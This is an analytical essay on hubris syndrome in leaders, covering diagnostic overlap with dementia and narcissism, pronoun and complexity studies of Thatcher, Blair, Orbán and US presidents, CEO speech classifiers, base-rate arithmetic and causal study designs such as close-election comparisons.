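Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, while he was trying to persuade the Senate to let the United States join the League of Nations. He refused compromises that might have won enough votes. Small strokes can make thinking less flexible, and The Carlat Report suggests that deteriorating blood vessels in Wilson's brain could explain his apparent hubris. But a decade earlier, as president of Princeton University, he had fought over a new graduate college until he lost. Historians disagree about whether he had already had minor strokes by then. If he had not, his stubbornness came from his character rather than from disease or the presidency.

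Frontotemporal dementia is the disease to consider when a leader's character changes in their fifties or sixties without any obvious stroke. It damages the front and sides of the brain. Its most common form first causes a loss of empathy, tact and restraint, often while memory is still good. Colleagues could easily mistake these symptoms for arrogance. Unlike hubris syndrome, it keeps getting worse after the person leaves office, and it also changes how they treat family and friends. A doctor can look for it with cognitive tests and brain scans, but only if the leader agrees.

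Assessors also have to apply these exclusions evenly. The Carlat Report says that Churchill "gets a pass" because alcohol, hypomania or, later in life, vascular disease might explain any hubristic behaviour. With so many alternatives, an assessor could excuse almost any elderly politician they admired. Lloyd George was not given a pass, although Davidson thought he too might have been bipolar.

### Narcissistic personality disorder

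*Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* lists the DSM's nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder as grandiosity, fantasies of unlimited success or power, a belief in being special, a need for admiration, entitlement, exploitativeness, lack of empathy, envy and arrogance. In his New York handout, Owen matched seven features of hubris syndrome to these criteria. Several of the seven share a criterion, so together they cover only five: grandiosity, fantasies, specialness, exploitativeness and arrogance. A diagnosis requires five, so by Owen's matching a leader with all seven features would have enough symptoms for narcissistic personality disorder, and only the age at which the symptoms began would separate the two conditions.

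The remaining four criteria are need for admiration, entitlement, lack of empathy and envy. None has a counterpart in Owen's handout, so an assessor should check whether the leader showed these traits in early adulthood. They are also harder to see from a distance than arrogance is. For example, politicians of every kind seek applause because it brings votes, so seeking it may not reflect a need for admiration.

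Another way to distinguish hubris from narcissism is to ask what the leader gets from power. On one view, hubristic leaders become intoxicated by their position and past successes, while narcissists use power to maintain an already inflated view of themselves. If so, narcissists should have sought admiration in every earlier job and look for a new source of it after leaving office, while hubristic leaders should have had no unusual need for it before gaining power. The idea is plausible, but it depends on motives, which outsiders can only infer. A leader may also fit both descriptions if early narcissism worsens with success.

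As with unmasking, the best witnesses are people who worked under the leader early on. Signs of distress may help too. *DSM‐5‐TR Criteria and Domains for Narcissistic Personality Disorder* describes high levels of distress, anxiety and suicidal thoughts in patients with the disorder, and serious relationship problems. A history of such problems would point towards a long-standing disorder. Their absence would tell us less, because narcissists who feel well may never see a psychiatrist.

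Owen and Davidson admitted they did not know exactly how hubris syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder. They noted that other researchers had described a form of the disorder that depends on circumstances. They also wondered whether hubris syndrome is a personality disorder at all, or something closer to a stress reaction, which begins when someone's situation changes and disappears when it changes back.

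Davidson later found few narcissistic, antisocial or similar disorders among British prime ministers, which gives Owen some support. The finding suggests that people with a full disorder seldom reach the highest office, and so counts against the simplest version of selection. It doesn't exclude selection for milder traits, or unmasking, and a biographer could easily miss narcissism in someone who had good reasons to hide it.

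Selten calls ruling out other disorders the most important challenge in validating the syndrome. He proposes two studies. One would recruit very successful young politicians and business people and follow them over time. In the other, a group of experts would observe heads of government who had been in office for more than eight or ten years. The first study would provide the missing baseline, but it would need a great many volunteers. At a rate of 5 in 44, about 88 volunteers would have to become heads of government before researchers could expect ten cases. The second would be easier to start, but it would begin years too late to show what the leaders used to be like.

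### How psychiatrists have received the idea

Russell was the syndrome's most prominent early supporter in psychiatry. According to Freedman, he thought it deserved careful consideration as a clue to a serious problem at the heart of government. But he also wanted to rewrite the criteria, so he did not endorse the list of 14 features. Selten describes Russell's response as positive but says the proposal had not led to lively discussion among mental health professionals by 2023.

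The psychiatrist Seamus MacSuibhne rejected the diagnosis in *What makes "a new mental illness"?* (2009). He objected that the leaders Owen describes are not suffering, and that the harm falls on society. He interpreted the diagnosis as a plea for rule by cabinet and parliament, and warned that people increasingly use the language of mental illness as rhetoric. The lack of suffering does not settle the question, because people often feel wonderful during a manic episode, and much of the harm from antisocial personality disorder falls on others. But MacSuibhne is right that showing a leader is dangerous does not show that they are ill.

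Owen's idea has a precedent. The Carlat Report points out that the ICD describes personality changes after trauma, chronic pain and chronic psychiatric illness, though those categories are in the tenth revision and not in the eleventh, which Selten follows. So psychiatrists have previously accepted that experience can change an adult's personality without damaging the brain, but in those cases the cause was suffering rather than success.

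Owen later treated the classification as secondary. *The Psychopathology of Power* (Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen, 2016) separates whether the condition is distinct enough to count as a disorder from whether the change happens at all. That distinction is reasonable, but an assessor still has to identify the cause because the remedy depends on it. Treatment may help a manic leader, and a change of prescription may help one on amphetamines, but a leader changed by power may need to give it up.

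### Judging a decision by its result

More broadly, Freedman objects that many of the symptoms are matters of opinion. He asks how anyone can tell when self-confidence becomes "excessive", when boldness becomes recklessness, or when moral conviction should give way to prudence. In practice, people often judge by the outcome. In 1982 Thatcher took what Freedman calls an enormous gamble by sending a naval force to recapture the Falkland Islands from Argentina. It succeeded, but he thinks that if it had failed, her premiership would have been short and people would still be debating her recklessness. She also gambled in deciding that she could do business with Mikhail Gorbachev, the incoming Soviet leader, and that turned out well too.

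Suppose a leader takes a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of success. An assessor who judges by results will call the decision bold if it succeeds and reckless if it fails, although the leader's state of mind when making it is the same in both cases.

Owen's defenders can reply that hubris syndrome concerns how leaders think and behave, so a reckless leader who gets lucky is still reckless. But feature 14, hubristic incompetence, requires that things go wrong, so a leader whose plans succeed can't show it. Five other features require assessors to judge what is reasonable: disproportionate concern with image (3), excessive confidence (7), exaggerated self-belief (8), loss of contact with reality (11) and recklessness (12). Assessors who know the outcome will be tempted to base that judgment on it.

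The other eight features concern a leader's motives, beliefs, way of speaking and attention to practical matters. An assessor can look for evidence of these in records made before anyone knew the outcome. Four of the five unique features are among the eight, so an assessor can find that a leader meets Owen and Davidson's rule without relying on results. Selten's version is more open to hindsight bias because it requires at least one form of rashness, though impulsivity and poor planning do show in the record of how a leader reached a decision.

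To judge whether Thatcher was reckless in the Falklands War, an assessor should look at what she knew when she sent the ships. The head of the navy had told her that Britain could and should retake the islands, while her defence secretary had serious doubts. She heard both views, which counts against recklessness. If she had refused to listen to the doubts, that would count as evidence of recklessness even though Britain won.

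Historians can also revise an established verdict of hubris. For decades, Owen says, people used hubris to explain every stage of Franklin Roosevelt's failed plan to enlarge the Supreme Court. Seventy-three years after the event, the historian Jeff Shesol argued that ego and emotion had played a part but that the plan was also "the product of reason". Many Americans already agreed that something had to be done about the Court. Owen praised Shesol's book for its great perception, even though it weakened a well-known example of hubris.

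Freedman adds that a bad decision is weak evidence of any disorder, because healthy leaders also make mistakes when they are tired, short of time, poorly informed or faced with officials who disagree. Arrogance is also not the only dangerous trait. The Shah of Iran was secretly dying of cancer when unrest spread in 1978. He wavered between opening up politics and crushing the opposition, and did neither. He had been on the throne for 37 years, and Freedman says that such supreme power encourages sycophancy and hubris, but the Shah's visible failing at the end was indecision. Illness can therefore hide hubris as well as imitate it. Freedman also doubts that even a healthy Shah would have had good options left.

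### Who makes the judgement

Nobody has yet shown that independent assessors agree about who has the syndrome, and even if they did agree, they could all be wrong. MacSuibhne explains that a diagnosis is reliable if different clinicians reach the same one, and valid if the patient really has the condition. Two assessors may agree only because they both know that a leader fell from power in disgrace.

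Owen and Davidson also do not seem to have settled the criteria before they chose the cases. The list of symptoms grew along with the list of leaders. MacSuibhne describes a 2008 article by Owen that listed 13 symptoms and suggested that a leader should show "three or four". The *Brain* paper a year later listed 14 and required at least three. Researchers often refine a definition as they learn more, but they then need to test it on new people. Otherwise, the definition may fit the original cases only because the researchers had those cases in mind when they wrote it.

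Owen's political loyalties also complicate his judgments, and not only of his opponent Thatcher. MacSuibhne reports that Owen named Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and James Callaghan as leaders untouched by hubris, and Callaghan had made Owen foreign secretary. Owen's verdicts may be right, but an assessor should give them more weight if someone with different loyalties reaches the same conclusions from the same documents.

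Many psychiatrists think they should not make such judgements about living people. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* polled psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, and published the opinions of many who considered him mentally unfit but had never met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a rule, now called the Goldwater rule, which forbids its members to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

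The rule binds only the association's members, but the reasons for it apply more widely. A diagnosis from a distance is more likely to be wrong, it can damage someone who has no chance to answer it, and it adds to the stigma of mental illness when people use it as a political insult. The best argument against the rule is that dangerous leaders will rarely agree to an examination, so if experts stay silent, the public may lack their knowledge when it is most needed. Selten hopes that official recognition of hubris syndrome would encourage open discussion of whether particular leaders have it.

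Assessors can avoid much of this conflict by reporting what a leader did and when, and leaving out the diagnosis. A company's directors don't need a psychiatric label to act on evidence that their chief executive used to welcome bad news and now dismisses the people who bring it.

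## How to look for the change in a leader's speech

Powerful people rarely agree to psychological tests, but they often speak in public. Parliaments, broadcasters and companies keep dated transcripts, some of them from well before the person gained power. An assessor can compare a leader's words in their tenth year in power with those in their first, without relying on anyone's memory.

Researchers looking for this change pay more attention to small words than to topics, because speakers choose their topics but seldom notice how often they say "I", "we" or "sure". The neurologist Peter Garrard, who led the best-known study of hubris in prime ministers' speech, argues in Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* that spontaneous speech is mostly automatic. If so, a leader's speech might reveal a change that the leader hasn't noticed or would rather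 hide.

The most popular measure is the We-to-I ratio, which is the number of first-person plural words a speaker uses divided by the number of first-person singular ones. Two features on Owen and Davidson's list are reasons to expect a high ratio in hubristic leaders. Feature 5 is treating one's own interests as the nation's, and feature 6 includes using the royal "we".

### Thatcher, Major and Blair at Prime Minister's Questions

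At Prime Minister's Questions, the prime minister answers MPs in the House of Commons. Prime ministers arrive well briefed, but they can't simply read out a finished speech. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2013) compared the answers of Thatcher, Major and Blair. Owen and Davidson judged that Thatcher and Blair had the syndrome and that Major, who served between them, did not. Owen was also one of the study's four authors.

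The researchers tracked how the frequency of words and phrases changed over each premiership. They also looked for words unusually common in the periods when a leader was supposedly hubristic. They expected more uses of "I" and "me" in those periods, more words such as "sure", "certain" and "confident", and more references to God or history.

They also calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable a speaker's choice of words is. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the different words, where *p* is each word's share of the text. Someone who used only four words, all equally often, would score 2 bits. If one of the four made up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each, the score would fall to about 1.4, because a listener could usually guess the next word. The researchers reasoned that recklessness and impulsiveness might make a leader's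 language less predictable.

In Blair's answers, "I", "me" and "sure" were among the words whose use rose most consistently over time. Entropy went up and down for all three prime ministers, but it tended to rise when Thatcher and Blair were supposedly hubristic. Thatcher's language became more complex towards the end of her premiership, and Blair's did before the invasion of Iraq. Both had a higher We-to-I ratio throughout their time in office than Major had at any point.

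This last result is weak evidence that power changed anyone. If Thatcher and Blair said "we" more than Major from the start, the ratio distinguishes them from Major but doesn't show that either changed. And with only three people, Major would have come lowest by chance one time in three even if the ratio had nothing to do with hubris.

The timing is weak evidence too. Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022) report in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* that Thatcher's ratio peaked in the year of her re-election. She won re-election in 1983 and 1987, both before 1988, when Owen and Davidson thought her syndrome began. Garrard and colleagues also recognised an earlier hubristic period, which began with the celebrations after the Falklands War in 1982 and later subsided, possibly because of Whitelaw's influence. That may describe her accurately, but the more such periods researchers accept, the more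 likely a fluctuating measure is to rise in one of them by chance.

The theory's predictions about pronouns also conflict, because more use of "I" and a higher ratio of "we" to "I" are both treated as signs of hubris, yet the first tends to lower the second. Suppose a prime minister says "we" 30 times and "I" 20 times in every thousand words, a ratio of 1.5. If "I" rises to 30 and "we" stays the same, the ratio falls to 1. Blair's increasing use of "I" therefore lowered his ratio unless his use of "we" grew at least as fast. If both signs count, almost any change in a leader's pronouns will seem to confirm the theory.

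"Sure" is better evidence than a word that nobody predicted, such as Blair's increasingly frequent "important", because the researchers named "sure" in advance. A search through a thousand words at the usual 5 per cent threshold should turn up about 50 that rise or fall by chance. "We shall" was reported for both leaders, but it is unusable without the original figures because Medical Xpress reports that it became more common over time, while the Maudsley Philosophy Group's summary reports that it became less common.

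The setting of Prime Minister's Questions also changed. Television cameras entered the Commons in November 1989, which gave Thatcher a much larger audience during her last year in office. In 1997 Blair replaced the two 15-minute sessions a week with a single half-hour one. Either change could have affected how a prime minister spoke, even if their personality stayed the same.

### Four Hungarian prime ministers

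Magyari and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Hungary. They collected 454 replies and brief interventions that four prime ministers made in parliamentary debates between 1998 and 2018, and had probably not written in advance. Hungarian speakers usually leave out "I" and "we" because the verb ending already shows who is acting, and they add the pronoun mainly for emphasis. The researchers therefore counted pronouns and verb endings separately.

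| Prime minister and term | First-person pronouns | Plural share | We-to-I ratio | Plural share of first-person verb endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 57 | 42% | 0.7 | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 58 | 31% | 0.4 | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 26 | 23% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 84 | 54% | 1.2 | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 42 | 38% | 0.6 | 36% |
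| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 203 | 57% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 229 | 54% | 1.2 | 40% |

Orbán and Gyurcsány both said "we" relatively more often in their second terms than in their first. Magyari and colleagues interpret this as a likely sign of growing hubris and suggest that re-election may encourage it.

The counts are small, especially for Gyurcsány. His first-term figure of 23 per cent represents about six uses of "we" and 20 of "I". With so few, his underlying share could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 42 per cent. His 84 second-term pronouns came from only 12 contributions, so one or two debates on a subject where "we" was the natural word could have raised the share considerably.

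The researchers tested the two men's pronouns together. For Orbán alone, the plural share of pronouns rose from 42 to 57 per cent, which is only just larger than chance would usually produce, even if each pronoun counts as a separate piece of evidence. His verb endings are more convincing, because there are far more of them and their plural share rose by a similar amount, from 32 to 46 per cent.

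It is less clear that holding power caused the rise. Orbán was in opposition for eight years between his first two terms, from 2002 to 2010, and his way of speaking might have changed then. His political position had also changed, because his party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, and a prime minister with that many MPs behind him has more reason to say "we".

The ratio did not keep rising either. Orbán's share of plural pronouns was slightly lower in his third term than in his second, and his share of plural verb endings fell from 46 to 40 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Magyari and colleagues had expected a steady ratio because, in their theory, hubris lasts as long as the conditions that triggered it. The result fits that theory but counts against the idea that the effect grows with each year in power. It also fits the simpler explanation that Orbán spoke for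 a larger group from 2010 onwards.

The study had no separate measure of hubris to check the pronoun ratio against. Gyurcsány's ratio in his second term was about the same as Orbán's in his third, although Gyurcsány never had a two-thirds majority and resigned in 2009. Either re-election made both men similarly hubristic, or the ratio measures something else.

### What "we" and "I" can mean

The ratio may partly measure rank. People of higher status tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) found that "we" was the most common pronoun for every president studied. A modest person who becomes prime minister may start to say "we" more often just because the job involves speaking for a government. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reply that the ratio also separates hubristic leaders from others of the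 same rank, but part of their evidence is Garrard's comparison of three prime ministers.

The word "we" is also ambiguous. *Who is we?* (2022) explains that in parliamentary debate it can refer to the government, a party, the whole chamber or the country. For hubris, the important case is a leader who says "we" and means "I", or who treats supporters as if they were the entire nation. Magyari and colleagues give an example from May 2010, when Orbán credited the election result to "we, the Hungarians of the 21st century". A computer that counts pronouns can't distinguish this from a minister sharing credit with colleagues, so someone has to read the sentences.

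In *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*, Brown and James (2025) examined prime ministers' speeches to their annual party conferences, from Clement Attlee's in 1946 to Keir Starmer's in 2024. They were studying how far prime ministers claimed a personal right to settle policy, not hubris syndrome. They counted phrases such as "I decided" and "I chose" and adjusted for the length of the speech.

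The largest jump came with John Major, the non-hubristic leader in Garrard's comparison. Both studies found that Major said "I" a lot, but they differ over what it meant. Garrard and his co-authors treated Thatcher's and Blair's preference for "we" as a mark of hubris, while Brown and James treated "I decided" as a leader's attempt to magnify their own role.

Major's behaviour in private suggests that neither count is a good guide to character. In cabinet, he heard every view before giving his own, whereas Thatcher announced her conclusion at the start and challenged her colleagues to disagree. Brown and James suggest that Major claimed so much in his speeches because he had to defend a European treaty he had negotiated himself and wanted to show that he could be a strong leader too.

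Thatcher shows the opposite mismatch. She scored lower than most of her successors, partly because she made her grandest claims in the plural. In 1989 she told her party that "we were the pioneers of world revolution". Counting "I decided" misses that remark, but counting "we" would also include Attlee's sincere statement that ministers "share the blame and credit" for everything the government did.

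In August 1981 John Hoskyns, the head of Thatcher's policy unit, sent her a memorandum that accused her of breaking every rule of good leadership and advised her to say "we" instead of "I" when she spoke about the government's achievements. If she took the advice, her We-to-I ratio would have risen because her staff wanted her to sound less self-important, and a researcher could have mistaken the rise for growing hubris. Brown and James think that she sometimes overdid it, most famously with "We have become a grandmother". The memorandum can't explain why her ratio was already higher than Major's before 1981, but it shows that leaders may sometimes choose their pronouns deliberately.

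The conference speeches contain some evidence of change over time. Thatcher made more personal claims from the mid-1980s onwards, as we would expect if power was affecting her. But Blair's first conference speech as prime minister, months after he took office, was already more self-referential than any earlier post-war prime minister's. Major made the most such claims in his early years, when his position was strongest. Liz Truss has the highest score, but it comes from a single speech, and her 49-day premiership was hardly long enough for power to have changed her.

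Boris Johnson scored even lower than Attlee because his speeches contained many jokes and very little policy. Brown and James say that there is little for the measure to assess when a leader avoids saying what the government will do, so they don't conclude that he was modest.

The six highest scores all belong to prime ministers who came after Thatcher. Brown and James think each prime minister's idea of the job influences the next one's, so Thatcher's example made it normal to claim more. A leader who says "I decided" may have picked up the habit from a predecessor, so an assessor should compare the leader with contemporaries as well as with the leader's own past.

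### Does hubris make speech simpler or more complex?

Garrard and his co-authors found that Blair's language became more complex before the Iraq War. *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* reports that other researchers found a fall in complexity after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Those researchers measured integrative complexity, which is how far a speaker recognises different sides of a question and connects them. Both results can be right, because a leader who uses a wide vocabulary to insist that there is only one side would score high on entropy and low on integrative complexity.

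Integrative complexity seems closer to what Owen had in mind, since a leader who despises advice should have little to say about other people's views. But *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) describes it as a state that depends on the situation, not as a lasting trait. George W. Bush's score also fell after the attacks, and New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, spoke more simply during crises. If a leader's hubris supposedly began with a war, the emergency could explain a drop in the score as well as hubris could.

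Elections have a similar effect. In 2007 the psychologists Felix Thoemmes and Lucian Conway published a study of the State of the Union addresses of 41 American presidents. In their first three years, presidents were more likely to acknowledge other opinions and possible pitfalls. In the fourth year, as they prepared to run again, the complexity of their speeches dropped sharply. Thoemmes and Conway scored the speeches by hand. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020) later reproduced the main findings with a computer program.

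An election campaign explains the fourth-year drop in complexity better than hubris does, because a campaign would affect presidents of every temperament on the same schedule. An assessor who had only one president's speeches might mistake the drop for hubris, but could check whether complexity recovers after the election. If it does, the president was probably simplifying for voters. If it stays low through a second term, hubris becomes more plausible, although the president might also have found that simple messages work.

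Political language as a whole has changed over longer periods. A study of presidential language since 1789, described in UT Austin's *Trump's simple, confident language has strong historical roots* (2019), found that analytic language began to decline around Woodrow Wilson's presidency and that a more confident tone had arrived by the 1950s. *Evolution of US Oral Political Language* (Savoy, 2026) found a similar simplification in televised presidential debates. From Richard Nixon in 1960 to Ronald Reagan in 1980, candidates averaged about 22 words per sentence. Donald Trump averaged 10 to 11 in his three campaigns and Joe Biden 12 to 14 in his two.

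Savoy wasn't looking for hubris, but his figures let us compare seven presidents' debates as candidates with their debates four years later, after a term in the White House. Both times they faced rivals in a similar format, so the comparison avoids some of the problems with Prime Minister's Questions.

| President | Words per sentence before first term | Words per sentence after first term |
|---|---|---|
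| Jimmy Carter | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| George H. W. Bush | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Bill Clinton | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| George W. Bush | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Barack Obama | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Donald Trump | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Joe Biden | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Sentences became longer for four presidents and shorter for the other three, with an average increase of about half a word across all seven. Seven people are too few to exclude a modest effect, and sentence length is a poor measure of hubris. But five of the seven changed by less than one and a half words, which shows how stable a person's way of speaking can be over four years in one of the most powerful jobs in the world. George W. Bush, the only one of the seven whom Owen and Davidson judged to have the syndrome, changed the least.

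Assessors could make the same kind of comparison with pronouns or integrative complexity. Thatcher answered questions in the Commons as education secretary from 1970 to 1974, so her answers then would make a better baseline for her later ones than Major's do. Blair had never been a minister before he became prime minister, so the nearest equivalent would be the questions he asked Major while leader of the opposition. But asking and answering call for different language.

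Unscripted speech is better for all of these comparisons, because speechwriters shape prepared texts and may change from year to year. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* found that GPT-4 used "we" less than any of the presidents in the study did, so an office that began drafting speeches with such a model could also suddenly lower its leader's We-to-I ratio.

### Training a computer to recognise hubris

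Researchers can let a computer find the telling words instead of choosing them by hand. Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022) tried this in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, using media interviews given by ten chief executives. They gave the software examples labelled "hubristic" and "non-hubristic", and it searched for patterns that separated the two.

The quality of such a system depends on its labels. The hubristic group was five executives, including Steve Jobs of Apple and Travis Kalanick, formerly of Uber, whom both hubris researchers and the media had described that way. The non-hubristic group was five executives, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Robert Iger of Disney, who had appeared in at least two rankings of successful or admired leaders. Nobody assessed either group against Owen and Davidson's criteria. A hubristic executive whose risky decisions had succeeded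 could easily appear in such rankings, so the software may have learned to tell criticised executives from praised ones.

The researchers began with 17 categories of words, such as "we", negations and words about money. They took these from *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (2019), an earlier study that reported consistent differences between hubristic and non-hubristic executives. Using these categories, five algorithms classified between 10 and 50 per cent of the executives correctly, when tossing a coin would average 50 per cent.

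The researchers then removed the categories that differed least between the two groups, leaving five, and accuracy rose to between 50 and 80 per cent. The five were pronouns as a whole, impersonal pronouns such as "it", auxiliary verbs, common verbs and tentative words. "We" was not among them as a separate category.

Part of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the categories by looking at the same ten people they then tested. The best result, 80 per cent, was eight correct answers out of ten. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. In five independent attempts, the chance of scoring that well at least once is about one in four. The five algorithms weren't independent, since they used the same data, but the calculation shows that a single good score is weak evidence with so few people.

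A second analysis used individual words instead of categories. The interviews contained 40,976 words, 1,645 of them distinct, and the software picked out those that best separated the groups. Its final accuracy ranged from 63 to 85 per cent. The useful words included "million", "money", "creative" and "can't". Akstinaite and colleagues connect "million" and "money" with a leader's concern for image, but a bank's chief executive has other reasons to mention money. With only five people in each group, the software could have separated them by what each company sold or how each executive liked to talk.

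The standard way to check for this is to test the system on people whose speech was not used to build it. Akstinaite and colleagues agree that this is the best test but say they had too little data to run it. An earlier study shows why the test matters. *Exploring Signs of Hubris in CEO Language* looked for signs of hubris in speeches by John Browne, the long-serving head of BP, then tried the same signs on the media owner Rupert Murdoch, with mixed results.

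Even a system that passed would show only that executives with a reputation for hubris talk differently from others. The study didn't compare their interviews from before and after they gained power, so it couldn't show that they once talked like everyone else. Akstinaite and colleagues hope that boards will one day use such software as an early warning, and a change in one person matters more for that than a difference between two groups.

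### What a positive result would mean

Suppose researchers did develop a good test, one that identifies 80 per cent of leaders who have hubris syndrome (its sensitivity) and clears 80 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented for illustration. An assessor applies the test to 1,000 heads of government, of whom 11 per cent have the syndrome, the base rate implied by Owen and Davidson's verdicts on 44 leaders.

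| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the syndrome | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Does not have it | 178 | 712 | 890 |
| Total | 266 | 734 | 1,000 |

Of the 266 leaders who test positive, only 88 have the syndrome, so a positive result is right about one time in three. Most positives are false alarms because leaders without the syndrome outnumber those with it eight to one. In a study like the one of chief executives, where half the sample is supposedly hubristic, about four in five positives from the same test would be right. Accuracy in a balanced sample therefore overstates how well a test would work on leaders in general.

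The answer also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows well. If it were 5 per cent, about one in six positive results would be correct, and if it were 24 per cent, slightly more than half would be. For nine in ten positives to be correct at the original 11 per cent, a test with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99 per cent.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an assessor tested a healthy leader once a year for ten years, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 89 per cent. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because a leader with an unusual way of speaking would tend to test positive every time.

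A negative result is more informative in this example, because it lowers the probability of the syndrome from 11 to 3 per cent. After a positive result, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as meeting minutes showing that the leader has stopped listening to objections. If that evidence were as accurate as the language test and independent of it, the two together would raise the probability to about two in three. A second analysis of the same speeches would add much less, because it could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

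## How to test whether power causes the change

Even a perfect measure of hubris would show only that a leader had changed, not that power caused the change. To establish the cause, researchers would need to know what the same person would have been like without power. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can approximate it well by assigning power at random or by comparing people who narrowly won power with people who narrowly missed it.

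### Why it isn't enough to compare leaders with other people

Suppose a researcher scores a group of chief executives for arrogance on a scale from 0 to 100 and finds an average of 60. The rivals they beat to the job average 50. That gap of ten points has two parts:

*observed gap = effect of power on the winners + gap that would have existed anyway*

The ten-point gap could come entirely from selection, if the winners were always more arrogant and power changed nobody, or entirely from power, if winners and losers started out alike. The researcher would see the same gap either way, and a larger sample would not show which explanation is right.

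Personality scores from before the appointment would help, but executives also grow older, richer and more tired, and some would have become more arrogant without the job. The researcher therefore also needs earlier scores for the rivals who lost. Even then, the winners may already have been changing differently from their rivals, for instance because a run of successes was making them arrogant and getting them promoted.

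A similar problem arises in studies of politicians. *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* points out that politicians who win often enough to reach a term limit may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their behavior in office.

Randomly assigning power solves this problem. A coin toss doesn't depend on character, so in a large enough group, the people who get power and those who don't will be alike on average. Any later difference between them must come from the power or from chance.

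However, random assignment does not rule out unmasking, because unmasking would also make people who receive power at random behave worse than people who don't. To tell unmasking from acquired change, researchers have to check whether the effect depends on what people were like beforehand and whether it continues after they lose power.

### Narrow winners and losers in Zambia

Researchers can't assign the presidency at random, but a very close election comes near to doing so. Candidates who win by a handful of votes probably resemble those who lose by a handful, since a chance event such as bad weather could have reversed the result. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, here the votes needed to win.

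In 2016 a team of political scientists used this design with Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost a local election. They wanted to know whether politicians learn reciprocity, the habit of returning favours, in office, or whether people who already have it are more likely to succeed in politics. Both groups played games that measured how much they returned another player's favours. Holding office made politicians more reciprocal.

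The difference between narrow winners and narrow losers is some of the best evidence that office can change a politician's behaviour, because selection can't easily explain it. But becoming more likely to return favours does not look like hubris. People who return favours are paying attention to what they owe others, which we would expect a contemptuous leader to do less. It isn't clearly a change for the better either, since bribery also depends on people returning favours.

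The games did not measure contempt, grandiosity or recklessness, so the study does not show whether office affects those. Local politicians have far less power than a head of government, and someone who has just won narrowly has good reason to stay on friendly terms with people. That reason is stronger in Zambia, where incumbents have often been at a disadvantage when they ran again. Owen's examples of hubris, by contrast, often follow a war or a big election victory. The study also compares winners with losers, so part of the difference between them could come from the effect of losing.

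Researchers could repeat the study with mayors or party leaders and measure how they treat subordinates instead of how they play games. They could not do this with prime ministers, because there are too few of them and hardly any won by only a few votes.

### The theory behind most of the experiments

Most psychologists who have studied power in the past twenty years have used a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. Guinote (2017) explains the reasoning in *How Power Affects People*. Powerful people have plenty of money, praise and opportunity, and few others can interfere with them. This activates the behavioural approach system, which directs people towards rewards, so they notice opportunities more, feel better, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and punishments, which activate an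 inhibition system. They become watchful, feel worse and hold back.

If the theory is right, it could explain why a leader becomes restless, reckless and impulsive (feature 12 on Owen and Davidson's list), and perhaps why they overrate their own judgement (7). It is less able to explain the features about History or God. It also doesn't explain the timing. The theory implies that people change as soon as they feel powerful, so a prime minister should change within the first few weeks, but Owen and Davidson put the onset in their five leaders between one and nine years after they took office.

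Guinote agrees that power spurs people to act, but thinks it does so by strengthening their pursuit of whatever goals matter to them. On her account, powerful people often control themselves better than others do, and neglect only what seems irrelevant to their goal. The two theories predict different kinds of bad leader. A prime minister who overrides colleagues for two years to get a treaty signed would fit Guinote's theory, while one who wrecks the treaty in a fit of temper would fit Keltner's. Selten's criteria for hubris syndrome require grandiosity together with some form of rashness, so the second prime minister fits them better.

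Guinote also observes that people who rise to power often behave much like people who already have it. Selection would produce the same pattern, so surveys of managers can't show whether power changes people.

### Kipnis and his student managers

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis ran one of the earliest experiments to assign power. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how he had 28 business students each supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers, while the rest had to rely on persuasion.

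The students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them. That isn't very surprising, since people tend to use the tools they have. More interestingly, they also rated the workers lower than the students without powers did, and only 35 per cent of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke afterwards, compared with 79 per cent of the students without powers. In groups of 14, that is about five people against eleven, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 20.

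Students without powers were also almost three times as likely to think that the workers were motivated from within, while those with powers tended to credit something external, such as pay. This suggests how contempt could grow. A manager offers a raise, sees output go up, and credits the raise. The worker now seems less able and less willing, so the manager relies even more on raises and threats. If this happened every week for ten years, the manager might come to think very little of anyone below them.

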